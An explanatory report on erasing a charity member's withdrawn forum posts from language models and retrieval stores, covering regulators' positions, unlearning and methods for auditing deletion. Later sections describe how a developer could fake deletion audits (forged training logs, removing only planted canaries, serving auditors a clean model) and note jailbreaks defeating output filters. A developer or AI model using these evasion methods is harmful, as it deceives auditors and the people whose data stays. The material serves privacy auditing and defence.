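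"Private retrieval" can refer to private information retrieval or to differential privacy. Private information retrieval is a cryptographic technique that lets somebody fetch an entry without the store's operator learning which one. It would protect a newcomer who is embarrassed to ask about fatigue, but not the member whose post answers her. Differential privacy, applied to a store, adds random noise to the embeddings or to the search scores. When Chakraborttii and colleagues added noise to stored embeddings, the mildest setting cut the overlap score of reconstructed text from 0.207 to 0.083, close to the level of unrelated English, but the search then found only 55.8% of the correct neighbours.

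A defence can also be present in the code but never run. *Mind the Hook* (2026) proposes a simple check that each privacy measure runs when the system handles real questions. The charity could run a similar check by asking about a barred post and inspecting the prompt the model receives.

### How logged answers carry a post into the weights

A year later, the charity fine-tunes a model on the best conversations from its logs to improve its chatbot. Some of the answers quote the Leeds post. Training on those answers raises the probability of "Leeds" and "9 March", as training on the post itself would have, so the weights now contain details about a member who agreed only to the store. This may be worse than training on the post directly, because if her post answers a common question, it could be in hundreds of logged answers, and repetition makes models memorise. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026)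 cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on generated text increased the extraction of personal data.

Companies often also train on logs with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rated highly. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) argues that this affects a model's style more than its recall of particular facts, so the usual extraction tests would not detect this training. The large providers say that by default they do not train on business customers' documents or the conversations about them, but customers have had no way to check.

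Chen and colleagues propose a test for whether a provider trains on customers' documents. An auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and gives high ratings to answers that respond to the marker in an odd style, such as with a particular row of emojis. If the provider trains on those documents, the marker should later make the odd style slightly more likely. The researchers trained 100 models on a question-answering task, half with the documents and half without. When planted examples made up 1% of the training data, the test identified 67% of the models trained with the documents, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The test can suggest that a provider uses customers' documents in general, but not that it used a particular person's post.

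A provider also passes the test if it removes the retrieved documents but trains on the questions, answers and ratings. Her sentence could still be in those answers. The charity would need to log which passages were used in each answer, and train on an answer only if every member whose passages were used in it had agreed to training.

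## How regulators have interpreted erasure requests against AI models

Once the Leeds post has reached the weights, through fine-tuning or the logs, the member's rights depend on whether running the model still counts as processing her data. Data protection authorities have mostly answered that question in non-binding documents. In guidance, a regulator explains how it expects to apply the law, but a court may disagree, and drafts can change before adoption. A company only has to obey legislation and the orders and judgments that regulators and courts address to it. An EDPB opinion has more force than ordinary guidance because the Board can issue a binding decision if a national regulator doesn't follow the opinion.

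### Whether a trained model contains personal data

The Hamburg data protection authority took the position most favorable to developers. Its *Discussion Paper: Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks names into tokens that also occur in many other words, and the weights record only how tokens relate to one another. The EU's Court of Justice has treated some meaningless-looking strings, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, as personal data, but the authority argues that those can be used to identify a particular person, while a token can't.

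If the authority is right, storing a model is not processing, and nobody can demand erasure from the weights. A company could lawfully use a model that somebody else had trained unlawfully. The member would keep her rights over the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

By this argument, a text file could not contain a name, since a single letter is as anonymous as a token. The test should be whether the weights make the model put the pieces back in order, which they do for memorised text. The authority also doubted that matching output proves memorisation, since a model can produce the right words by chance. But Cooper and colleagues found that chance explains very little once a passage runs to 50 tokens, and Ahmed and colleagues showed with *Harry Potter* that extraction doesn't always take unusual effort. Those experiments came after the Hamburg paper, though the attacks on GPT-2 and ChatGPT came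 before it.

The authority is on firmer ground with the typical record. One post among trillions of tokens probably leaves nothing that anyone could get out.

The Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the Board replied that it depends on the model. Information from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read.

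Some models can never count as anonymous, in the Board's view, because their purpose is to supply personal data from their training. Its examples are a model fine-tuned to mimic somebody's voice and one designed to answer questions about particular people. For any other model, two likelihoods have to be insignificant:

1. that somebody extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
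2. that somebody obtains such data by querying the model, intentionally or not.

The regulator has to consider every means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. It should also consider what a person with direct access to the weights could do, and what would happen if the model leaked. The developer has to supply the evidence, and the Board expects most models to need a thorough evaluation.

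Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a model that reproduces even one person's details would fail the test, however low the average likelihood. A large general-purpose chatbot that can output the birthdays of politicians seems almost certain to fail.

Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* calls this a high bar. It is also vague, because "insignificant" has no numerical threshold. The likelihood of extracting a passage grows with the number of attempts, so a developer and a regulator could each pick the figure they prefer. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* warns that national authorities may reach different results, since they already disagree about anonymisation in general.

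The test also classifies whole models, while an erasure request concerns one person. A model that outputs a politician's birthday is not anonymous, but it may still hold nothing from the twelve posts. A developer whose model is found not to be anonymous could therefore still reply that the model holds none of her data. Checking that claim would require testing the model for her posts specifically. Searching its outputs for her exact words might not be enough, since the Board also lists membership inference among the ways an outsider may learn about a model's training data.

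France's regulator, the CNIL, turned the Board's test into a procedure in guidance it finalised in July 2025. A developer looks for signs that its model may have memorised people's data and, unless the risk is plainly insignificant, tests the model by attacking it and documents the results. The CNIL also treats the model separately from the system around it, so the weights may remain subject to the GDPR while a system with robust filters and restricted access falls outside it. This is convenient for a company that only uses the system, but the conclusion depends on the filters working, and it wouldn't cover a copy of the weights without them.

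The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has held since its 2020 guidance on AI that models can contain personal data, either by design or because an attacker can reconstruct it. According to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data protection changes from 10 AI developers, turns to agents*, the ICO's report of 8 October 2026 sets out a position on foundation models, the large general models on which other products run. Jameson's *Mind the gap* compares the British and EU positions on five topics, including whether models contain personal data, and finds them broadly aligned. The British answer, like the EU's, is therefore presumably that it depends on the model. Poireault (2026) reports, in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, that the ICO is worried by growing evidence that outsiders can extract training data, which suggests the regulator thinks at least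 some models hold such data.

Courts have split on a similar question in copyright law, whether a model stores copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, even though the lyrics were stored only as weights. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, did not store Getty Images' photographs. Both are first-instance copyright rulings and don't decide what counts as personal data.

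### What the answer means for withdrawn consent

The Board's Opinion covers models that were trained unlawfully. If personal data remains in such a model, the regulator decides case by case whether the original breach also makes later use unlawful. A different company that runs the model should have checked where the data came from, in more detail when the risk is higher. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not make running it unlawful.

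The charity's case differs because it had the member's consent when it trained the chatbot, but the same reasoning seems to apply. If nobody can extract her data from the weights by any reasonable means, none of her personal data is left to erase, and Article 7(3) protects the training, which was already finished. If somebody can extract it, the charity is still storing her data and has lost its only legal ground for doing so.

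However, the charity can't take this directly from the Opinion because, according to Mondaq, the Board left special category data, which includes health data, out of the Opinion's scope.

### Cost as a reason not to retrain

Suppose the weights do hold her data. Under the ICO's 2020 guidance on AI, a controller in that position might have to retrain the model without the data or delete the model. The ICO added that this shouldn't be prohibitively expensive for an organisation that manages its models well. That was reasonable for the models most organisations had in 2020, and it still is for the charity's short fine-tuning run.

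When the ICO consulted on generative AI in 2024, developers of large models mainly argued that retraining to remove one person's influence was impractical or technically infeasible, according to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*. They wanted to handle erasure in the application instead, particularly with output filters. Civil society groups replied that if developers cannot uphold people's rights, developing and deploying the models is unlawful.

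In its February 2025 guidance on individual rights, the CNIL said that a developer whose model contains personal data should retrain it unless this would be disproportionate. The developer may retrain periodically to deal with several requests at once. Where retraining would be disproportionate, the developer can use filters instead, provided it shows that they are effective and robust. How much the CNIL expects depends partly on how sensitive the data is and what harm its disclosure could do.

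The CNIL's compromise is practical, but it is hard to find in Article 17, which has no exception for expensive deletions. The GDPR's drafters made allowances for effort where they wanted to, as in Article 19, which covers telling recipients about an erasure. The CNIL therefore has to rely on the more general principle that data protection must be balanced against other rights, including the freedom to run a business. A court might accept that argument, or it might conclude that the exceptions in Article 17(3) already strike that balance.

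The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce was less accommodating. Its preliminary report of May 2024 said that developers cannot use technical impossibility to justify non-compliance, because the GDPR requires them to consider data protection when they design a system. CIPL, a policy centre that answered the ICO's consultation, quotes the same report on the duty to build in safeguards. A similar argument applies to cost, since removing one person from a large model is expensive because the developer trained it on everyone's data together in a single run. Developers can truthfully object that alternatives such as SISA and FlexOlmo are recent or reduce accuracy, but they could also have left the personal data out.

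The argument that retraining costs too much looks weakest when the legal basis is consent. Withdrawing consent has to be as easy as giving it, and a controller whose model costs $7 million to retrain could have known the cost before asking for consent. A developer relying on legitimate interests never offered people the option to withdraw consent, and a person who objects has to accept some weighing of their interests against the developer's.

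Approximate unlearning would solve the problem if it worked reliably. In December 2024, the ICO acknowledged that the technique had not yet proved feasible in practice, according to Skadden's *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025). In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB mentions unlearning as something developers may try when people report that a model has reproduced their data. The EDPB treats it as one of several measures that can help a developer justify relying on legitimate interests, but this does not amount to accepting it as erasure.

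### Whether a filter counts as erasure

Regulators agree more about filters than about retraining. In May 2024 guidance, Germany's conference of federal and state data protection authorities (DSK) said that suppressing unwanted output is not generally erasure under Article 17, since the data may still be in the model, but accepted that filters can help protect people. The ICO took much the same view in its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024). A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series* summarises the response as a warning that using a filter is not the same as deleting data from the model.

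The ICO doubted both that unlearning worked and that filters were enough, but still expected developers to let people exercise their rights. Skadden complained that the regulator had not provided a mechanism for doing so. A developer could reasonably conclude that retraining was the only safe option, or that the ICO did not expect full compliance.

Privacy International, a campaign group, wanted the ICO to go further. Its *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* calls filters inherently unreliable because they cannot cover every use and people keep finding new jailbreaks. The group argues that companies should not distribute generative models, or offer services based on them, until people have adequate means to exercise their rights.

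The evidence on filters supports the first point. The proposed ban is harder to defend as a general rule, because it would also stop companies from offering a model that contains no data about the people who complain. Privacy International argues more convincingly that personal data must be protected at least as strongly as copyrighted material. A company that can find and block a song lyric can hardly claim that it can't do the same for a patient's post.

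The CNIL allows filters as a fallback, but it would rather they use general rules to keep personal data out of answers than a blacklist of people who have made requests. ChatGPT's block on the name "David Mayer" illustrates the problem with blacklists.

Two complaints by noyb concern the limits of filtering. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking other information about the person. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had described as a convicted murderer of two of his own sons. The story was invented but included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT later began searching the web for information about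 people and stopped repeating the story, but noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model.

These are allegations, and they concern accuracy more than consent. No training text contained the claim that Holmen was a murderer, so retraining without his data might not have stopped the model from producing other false claims about him. A filter or a retrieved web page may well be the better remedy for a false statement, but removing twelve true posts that a model has memorised requires changing its weights.

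Italy's regulator issued a binding order about ChatGPT's false statements. It blocked the service in March 2023 and in April set out the conditions for its return. One condition was that people could have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased. OpenAI added a way to make such requests, and the service came back within weeks. The order did not require OpenAI to train a new model.

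### When the developer cannot identify the person

A developer may also say that it cannot tell which data belongs to the person asking. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that can show it cannot identify someone does not have to act on their erasure request unless they provide information that makes identification possible. Several companies and industry groups raised this in the ICO's consultation.

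The ICO did not accept Article 11 as a general excuse. Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response* explains that controllers must assess case by case whether they can identify the person. If they can't, they must tell the person and provide easy ways to supply more information. The law firm concludes that Article 11 offers less relief than some had hoped.

The member could send the charity her twelve posts. A developer can use them to search its training set for matching text and to prompt the model with the opening of each post, even if it stripped out her username long ago. A developer's claim that it can't find a person is more plausible when she knows only that it scraped "something" about her. The claim may also be true of paraphrases in which nothing identifies her. But it becomes less convincing the more easily the model reveals facts about a recognisable person.

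To have her data removed, she has to give the developer another copy of it, which the developer then needs to keep separate from its training data.

### Orders to delete whole models

American regulators have gone further than European ones in making companies destroy models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has done so in several settlements. These bind the companies concerned:

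| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo app (2021) | It kept the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them, and misled users about face recognition | Those users' photos, face data used without express consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Its Kurbo app collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent | The children's data and any algorithms derived from it; it also paid $1.5 million |
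| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain (2023) | Its face recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and it had not taken reasonable precautions | The images and any models or algorithms developed from them; it also had to stop using such systems for security for five years |

Everalbum is the case closest to a withdrawal of consent, since some of the photos came from users who had deactivated their accounts. The FTC required the company to delete the models because it had built them with data it should not have used. The FTC did not ask how much of any one face the weights retained or whether anyone could extract it, so its decision avoided the debate about memorisation.

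But the orders are weak precedents for the member with the twelve posts. The FTC was punishing companies for breaking the law and wanted to deny them what they had gained from it, whereas the charity did nothing wrong when it trained on her posts. The models were also specialised, and a company can lose a specialised model without closing. None of the three orders came from one person withdrawing consent, and it's hard to imagine a regulator ordering a company to scrap a general-purpose model for that reason.

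In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB says European regulators may order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the dataset or even the model itself, if that is proportionate. In August 2024, the Irish regulator had gone to court over the social network X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected over about three months. On 4 September, X made that commitment permanent, and the Irish regulator asked the EDPB for its opinion. The commitment protected the posts from further training but did not settle what to do about weights already trained on them.

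### California's definition

California settled part of the question with AB 1008, a 2024 law in force since January 2025. It amended the state's consumer privacy act so that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed or encrypted files and AI systems that can output personal information. A developer there can no longer argue, as the Hamburg authority did, that information stops being personal merely because it has been encoded in a model's weights.

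The law refers to AI *systems* that can output the information, so a company might argue that a system with a good filter no longer can. The opposing argument is that one successful jailbreak proves it still can. The state's right to deletion applies to information that a business collected from the consumer, which fits forum posts much better than scraped web pages. The privacy act mainly covers for-profit businesses above a certain size, so it probably wouldn't cover a patients' charity.

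The definition does not specify how to delete anything from a model's weights. California's regulations allow a business to comply by erasing, deidentifying or aggregating the information. A developer would have difficulty arguing that training counts as aggregation if the model can reproduce the text.

### How the law treats a retrieval store

The passages in a retrieval store are an ordinary collection of personal data, so none of this uncertainty applies to them. A controller that has lost its only legal ground for holding them must delete them. No anonymity test applies, and the controller can't plausibly call the deletion disproportionate.

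The DSK addressed retrieval-augmented systems in guidance published in October 2025. It sees some advantages in them, since answers can be more accurate and up to date, and organisations keep more control because they can correct or delete documents in the store. But it treats the language model as a separate problem. Adding a document store does not make an unlawfully trained model lawful, and deleting a document from the store does not remove anything from the model's weights. The guidance is not binding, but it follows closely from the text of the GDPR.

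The EDPB's reasoning about weights applies more strongly to embeddings, because each embedding comes from one identifiable passage and an attacker can often recover names from it. A controller that deletes the text but keeps the embeddings has probably not finished the erasure. Embeddings are the only part of the store that a developer might argue doesn't count as personal data, because they look like meaningless numbers.

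The rules for backups remain unclear. The EDPB recommends that controllers follow established standards for destroying data securely, but has not yet said how quickly they must delete backups. California's regulations are more specific and more lenient. They let a business leave information it has been asked to delete in a backup until it restores the backup or next uses it for a commercial purpose.

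A store also makes it clearer who has to act. According to the ICO, one large developer argued in a consultation response that the organisations deploying its models should be mainly responsible for people's rights. That is usually right for a store, because the charity runs it and can delete from it, but the charity can only pass on a request about a model that somebody else trained.

### The position in late 2026

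The ICO has made the most visible recent effort to change developers' practices. In 2025 it began supervising eleven developers. It chose them by how likely they seemed to break the rules, how much of the UK market they held and whether they trained on riskier kinds of data. By October 2026, ten of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had made or promised changes. The ICO paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into Grok.

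These are commitments, not orders, although the ICO says it is monitoring them and will intervene against companies that expose people to avoidable harm. Stan says they include stronger ways for people to exercise their rights, but the specific examples in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* are changes to documents and don't remove anyone's data from a model. Anthropic now explains the different purposes for which it processes the data of people who don't use its products, and Apple will describe its safety measures and exclusion filters.

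The ICO also conceded that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with data protection law, and said it was raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government. That could lead to clearer duties for developers or weaker data protection rights. In May, the ICO (2026) listed a code of practice on AI among its plans for the following twelve months. The code will be statutory, according to Poireault, so it should carry more weight than the consultation response.

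In the EU, erasure is the most common subject in the EDPB's register of final cross-border decisions, with more than 500 decisions. Yet none of the seven recurring problems in the Board's February report on erasure is specific to AI models. Nine of the 32 participating authorities opened or continued formal investigations, so some decisions may follow. The EDPB announced with the report that its 2026 joint action is about transparency.

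The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft it put out for consultation in July, deal with data at an earlier stage. The Board suggests that developers exclude certain sources from the start, delete or anonymise personal data as soon as possible, make it easier for people to exercise their rights, and limit memorisation. These measures can help a developer show that its legitimate interests outweigh those of the people whose data it scraped. The draft doesn't cover data that an organisation already holds, such as data from the charity's own forum.

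The Board makes a concession on health data and other special categories. A developer that collects some by accident may escape the strict prohibition in Article 9. According to Jameson's summary, the processing must resemble a search engine's, the collection must be unintentional and hard to foresee, and the developer must take steps to keep the data from spreading. The Board borrowed this from a court ruling on search engines. The comparison is a little strained because a model, unlike a search engine, has no links that can be removed in seconds.

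The Digital Omnibus could write a similar concession into the GDPR itself. Under the Commission's original proposal, a developer that found sensitive data in its training set or model would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could keep the data but would have to prevent it from appearing in answers or reaching third parties. Output suppression would then be a lawful substitute for deletion, a status the DSK and the ICO have so far refused to give it. The member states' version of October 2026 allows suppression only where deletion is technically impossible. That exception is much narrower, because retraining a large model may take disproportionate effort but is certainly possible.

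## Proving that data has been removed

Suppose the charity tells the member that her twelve posts are gone. A controller must be able to demonstrate GDPR compliance, so an auditor may ask for evidence. The evidence needed depends on what the charity claims. It might say that it ran a certain procedure, such as repeating the fine-tuning without her posts. It might say that the new chatbot is equivalent to one that never trained on them. Or it might say only that nobody can extract the posts from the chatbot.

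One of these claims can be true while another is false. Retraining without a member's posts doesn't remove what other members quoted from them, and a filter can hide posts that are still in the weights. Equivalence is the hardest to check, because exact unlearning is defined over a distribution of models and the auditor has only one model. Xu and colleagues point out in their survey that agreement on a set of test questions doesn't establish equivalence.

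### Why the weights cannot prove it

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model's weights can never prove unlearning, because training with a record and training without it can produce the same weights. Training software usually takes a batch of examples, works out how each would shift the weights, and applies the average. In a model with a single weight, a batch might contain a post from a member who has withdrawn consent, which would shift the weight by 3, and another post that would shift it by 1, so the average is 2. A batch of two posts from other members that would each shift the weight by 2 has the same effect, so nobody could tell from the weight which batch the software had used.

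A developer could fake a training log to make it look as if a model was trained without the posts of someone who has withdrawn consent. The log lists the batch used at each step and the resulting weights, so that an auditor can repeat a step and check whether the weights match. The auditor has to allow a small difference because chips don't always round numbers in the same way. A dishonest developer can therefore replace each logged batch that contained those posts with one that would have had nearly the same effect, without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the algorithm it ran, and only if outsiders can scrutinise the run.

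Large batches make substitutes easier to find. The probability that a batch's average update lies more than ε from the overall average is at most σ²/(*b*ε²), where *b* is the number of examples in the batch and σ² measures how much their updates vary. As *b* grows, all batches have about the same effect. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With 1,000 examples per batch, random sampling was enough to find substitutes that reproduced the logged weights to within about 10⁻⁶.

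The argument rules out proof, but the weights can still give evidence that a removal failed, though they can't show that one succeeded. If a model reliably completes "I got my diagnosis in" with "Leeds on 9 March", it could in principle have learned this from posts that have nothing to do with her, but it's vastly more likely that it trained on her post or a copy.

### Forged logs for language models

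Thudi and colleagues left language models to future work, and later results suggest that forging is harder than their experiment implied. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors from forged batches with the harmless differences that appear when somebody honestly repeats a training step. Their four models included a small, 658,000-weight transformer, the design that language models use. At ordinary numerical precision, when the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the harmless differences, so an auditor who had measured those differences would catch the forgery.

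Unfortunately, forging is easiest when one person withdraws a post, because the post is one example among many in its batch and the forger can leave the others alone. When a single example was replaced in a batch of 100 and training used bfloat16, a low-precision number format that developers commonly use to train large language models, the forgery errors were about the same size as the harmless differences or ten times larger. Forging was also easier when the model already predicted the example well, since the example then barely shifts the weights. This makes forging easier late in training, but if the software used a post several times, the forger needs a convincing substitute for each use.

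*The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, the chance of randomly finding a record that can stand in for another is vanishingly small unless somebody engineers one. But forum members create such records by accident, which is a further reason for doubt. If somebody quoted her post in full, the quotation has nearly the same effect on the weights as the original.

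Checking the log of a large model is also impractical. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving it after each of 100,000 training steps would take 1.4 petabytes. To check every step, an auditor would have to repeat the whole training run. An auditor who repeated 100 random steps would have a 0.1% chance of picking a single forged one. Nobody seems to have forged a log for a large language model, but an auditor would probably miss it if somebody did.

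### Tests with planted records

An auditor can instead test the model for traces of the data. Auditors plant invented records, called canaries, in the training data to measure how often the test gives false alarms. They then use membership inference to check whether the model responds differently to the canaries than to similar records it wasn't trained on.

Suppose the auditor invents 1,020 posts, picks 20 at random, and has the charity add them to the training files. The other 1,000 are controls. The charity trains its chatbot, receives a request to delete the 20 posts, and applies its removal method. The auditor then computes the probability the new chatbot assigns to each post and sets a threshold that only 50 of the 1,000 controls exceed, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%.

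If the removal worked, the 20 planted posts are like the controls, and on average one of them will exceed the threshold by chance. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so a single flagged post is not good evidence that the removal failed. Four or more would exceed the threshold only 1.6% of the time, so an auditor who finds four does have good evidence of failure.

Finding fewer than four proves much less. Suppose the removal left faint traces, so that each planted post has a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold instead of 5%. The auditor would then find four or more only 13% of the time, and the charity would usually pass. With stronger traces, which gave each post a 30% chance, the audit would catch the failure 89% of the time. (These figures treat the posts as independent.)

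The auditor could also run the test on the member's own twelve posts. Even if the chatbot had never trained on them, there would be a 46% chance that the test would wrongly flag at least one. The member also has no set of control posts that differ from hers only by chance. The charity would have to compare her posts with ones by other people or from other years, and the test might detect differences in style rather than training.

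*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) presents a more rigorous version of this test. The auditor repeatedly trains a model with a random selection of batches, has the algorithm unlearn them, and guesses from the resulting model which batches were selected. The number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε, which measures how far the unlearned model can differ from one that never saw the data. Any outcome can be up to e^ε times more likely with one model than with the other, so the two are indistinguishable if ε is 0.

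The audit was tested on images and on text by Shakespeare. Two methods with mathematical guarantees got very small bounds, while gradient ascent and other methods without guarantees often got bounds above 50. Since e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹, those methods were far from equivalent to retraining. But a small bound shows only that this audit failed to find a problem. The audit also requires many training and unlearning runs, so it is better suited to approving a method on small models than to checking one deletion from a large model.

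Canary tests on language models are less dependable than the arithmetic suggests. Graßhoff and colleagues cite studies in which many methods were unreliable at identifying memorised data and sensitive to the wording of the canaries and prompts. A model may memorise a string of random digits more or less strongly than a patient's story, so removing one doesn't guarantee that the other is gone. The tests also require control over the training data, which an organisation using somebody else's model doesn't have.

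### How a provider could fake a pass

The charity knows which posts the auditor planted, because it added them to the training files. It could remove those 20 thoroughly and leave the member's 12 alone. The auditor could prevent this by publishing its 20 posts on the forum from an ordinary account, but then patients would read invented medical stories.

Some researchers have proposed that users test for deletion themselves. A user hides a trigger in her data that teaches the model an odd response, asks for deletion, and then checks whether the trigger still works. According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, work from 2024 showed that a dishonest provider can cheat on such tests. If the auditor can only send questions, a provider could pass by filtering out the trigger. It could also give the auditor a clean model and everyone else the old one.

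If the auditor keeps a cryptographic hash of the old model (a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does), the charity can't pass off the old file as a retrained model. But a few extra training steps would change the hash while leaving most of what the model had memorised in place.

### Proving how the developer trained the model

Because of these tricks, Thudi and colleagues recommended verifiable computation, in which the developer proves that it ran a particular program on particular data. The developer can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation is correct without revealing the private data or weights. It first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the dataset that prevents it from changing the data later, and then proves that each training step was computed correctly from the committed data.

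*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for withdrawals. When somebody withdraws a record, the trainer keeps the original commitment, switches the record off with a hidden bit, and retrains. The trainer can't secretly add new data, because every proof refers to the dataset committed to at the start. It also can't choose convenient batches, because a verifiable random function picks them. With 1,024 records and batches of ten, this reduces the forger's options from about 3 × 10²³ possible batches to 103 in each pass through the data.

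The system can also detect records that affect the weights in nearly the same way as the withdrawn one, such as a quotation of her post in another member's reply, but it can't determine what should be done about them. Deleting the quotation may infringe that member's rights, and a malicious user could exploit a rule requiring such deletions to have other people's data removed.

Proving one training step took 0.94 seconds on an ordinary computer, for a network with four hidden neurons. Language models need different techniques. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a proof that a developer computed LoRA updates correctly on specified data, and Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, link a released model to a public starting model and a committed dataset. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected the costs:

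| System | What it proves | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | Each fine-tuning step of a model with 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds per step on one chip, about 1,000 times the step itself |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Each fine-tuning step (model size not reported) | 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four chips |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on texts chosen by an auditor | 41 to 131 seconds for 512 tokens, for the operations covered |

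The charity could afford a thousandfold overhead for fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning takes 1,000 steps, VeriLoRA's proofs would take between 34 and 69 hours on one chip, which would cost less than $150 at $2 an hour. The same overhead would be far too expensive for a model trained from scratch. FlexOlmo's public model cost roughly $74,000 in chip time, so proving its training would cost about $74 million.

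*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids that computation by leaving the training run out of the proof. The auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well its committed model predicts them, without revealing the weights. The computation needed doesn't depend on how long training took. When a member withdraws consent, the auditor could submit their posts along with some controls and know that the scores came from the committed model. This would make a membership test harder to fake, but the test would still have the same false alarms and misses.

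The developer must also show that the model answering customers is the one its proof covers. Xia and colleagues report that one system takes almost 15 minutes to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. They also list a much faster system from the company Attestable, which reports 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-weight model. At that speed, a developer could prove which model is producing a chatbot's answers as it gives them.

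Trusted hardware is an alternative that takes less computation. A protected area of a chip runs the training and signs a statement of which program ran on which data, but the auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Another option is to have several providers run the same computation and to investigate any disagreement, which works if at least one of them is honest.

### Checking a retrieval store

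The same claims are easier to check for a store, because an auditor can look up its entries. To show that it ran the deletion, the charity can log when the request came in, which passages it covered, and when the software removed them from the index, the cache and the other places that held copies. If each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, and the charity regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider, it can't rewrite the history later without somebody noticing, although it can still write a false entry to begin with. Xu and colleagues similarly note that a contractor's confirmation of deletion doesn't verify that the deletion happened.

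A commitment to the store's contents, usually a Merkle tree, is stronger evidence. The software hashes every passage, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any passage changes the root. To show that a passage is in a store of a million, the charity needs only the passage and about 20 hashes. If the tree is sorted by passage number, the charity can also show that a passage is missing by proving that the passages numbered on either side of it are now neighbours. The charity would publish one root before the deletion and another after it.

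That proves passage 4,127 is no longer in the committed store. It doesn't prove that her sentence isn't in passage 9,310, where somebody quoted it, or that the chatbot searches the committed store rather than an older copy.

*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that an operator searches an older copy of its store. The operator publishes a commitment to each version of the store. If somebody challenges a search result, the operator produces a zero-knowledge proof that the published search method returns that result on the committed version. Anyone can check the proof in milliseconds, and producing it was up to 22 times faster than with the researchers' own simpler design.

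Besides generating proofs, the operator has to rearrange the index into a fixed shape and do so again whenever the data changes. For a million long embeddings, this raised the time to build the index from about 6 minutes to 76 in the more accurate configuration. A configuration that needed less computation to prove took 5 minutes but found fewer of the right entries. V3DB also can't force an operator to produce a proof, and something else has to establish which version is current.

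*Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with a different case, where the data's owner is honest but the cloud company that hosts the store may not be. In the simplest solution, the cloud company sends the user every embedding that the search visited, with the hashes needed to check them, and the user repeats the search. In one test this came to 77.61 megabytes per question. The paper's own scheme, VIDA, replaces the embeddings with short commitments and cuts data transfer time by up to 99.2% compared with earlier methods. VIDA would let the charity check on its host, but it wouldn't help a member who distrusts the charity itself.

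### Citations and repeated questions

If the software attaches to each answer a list of the passages it put in the prompt, an auditor can also check that none of the woman's passages appear after the deletion. The list has to come from the software, because a language model asked to name its sources may leave some out or invent them. If the chatbot mentions Leeds and 9 March and none of the listed passages contains them, the details probably came from another copy, in the weights, a cached answer or an agent's memory.

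The auditor collects questions that fetched her posts before the deletion and asks them again afterwards. If 60 varied questions return none of her posts, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 questions of that kind would, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 5%. The result doesn't apply to other kinds of question. The auditor also has to repeat the test later, because restoring a backup could bring the posts back. Xu and colleagues' framework requires tests at several times after the deletion and counts a claim as unsupported if any necessary check is missing.

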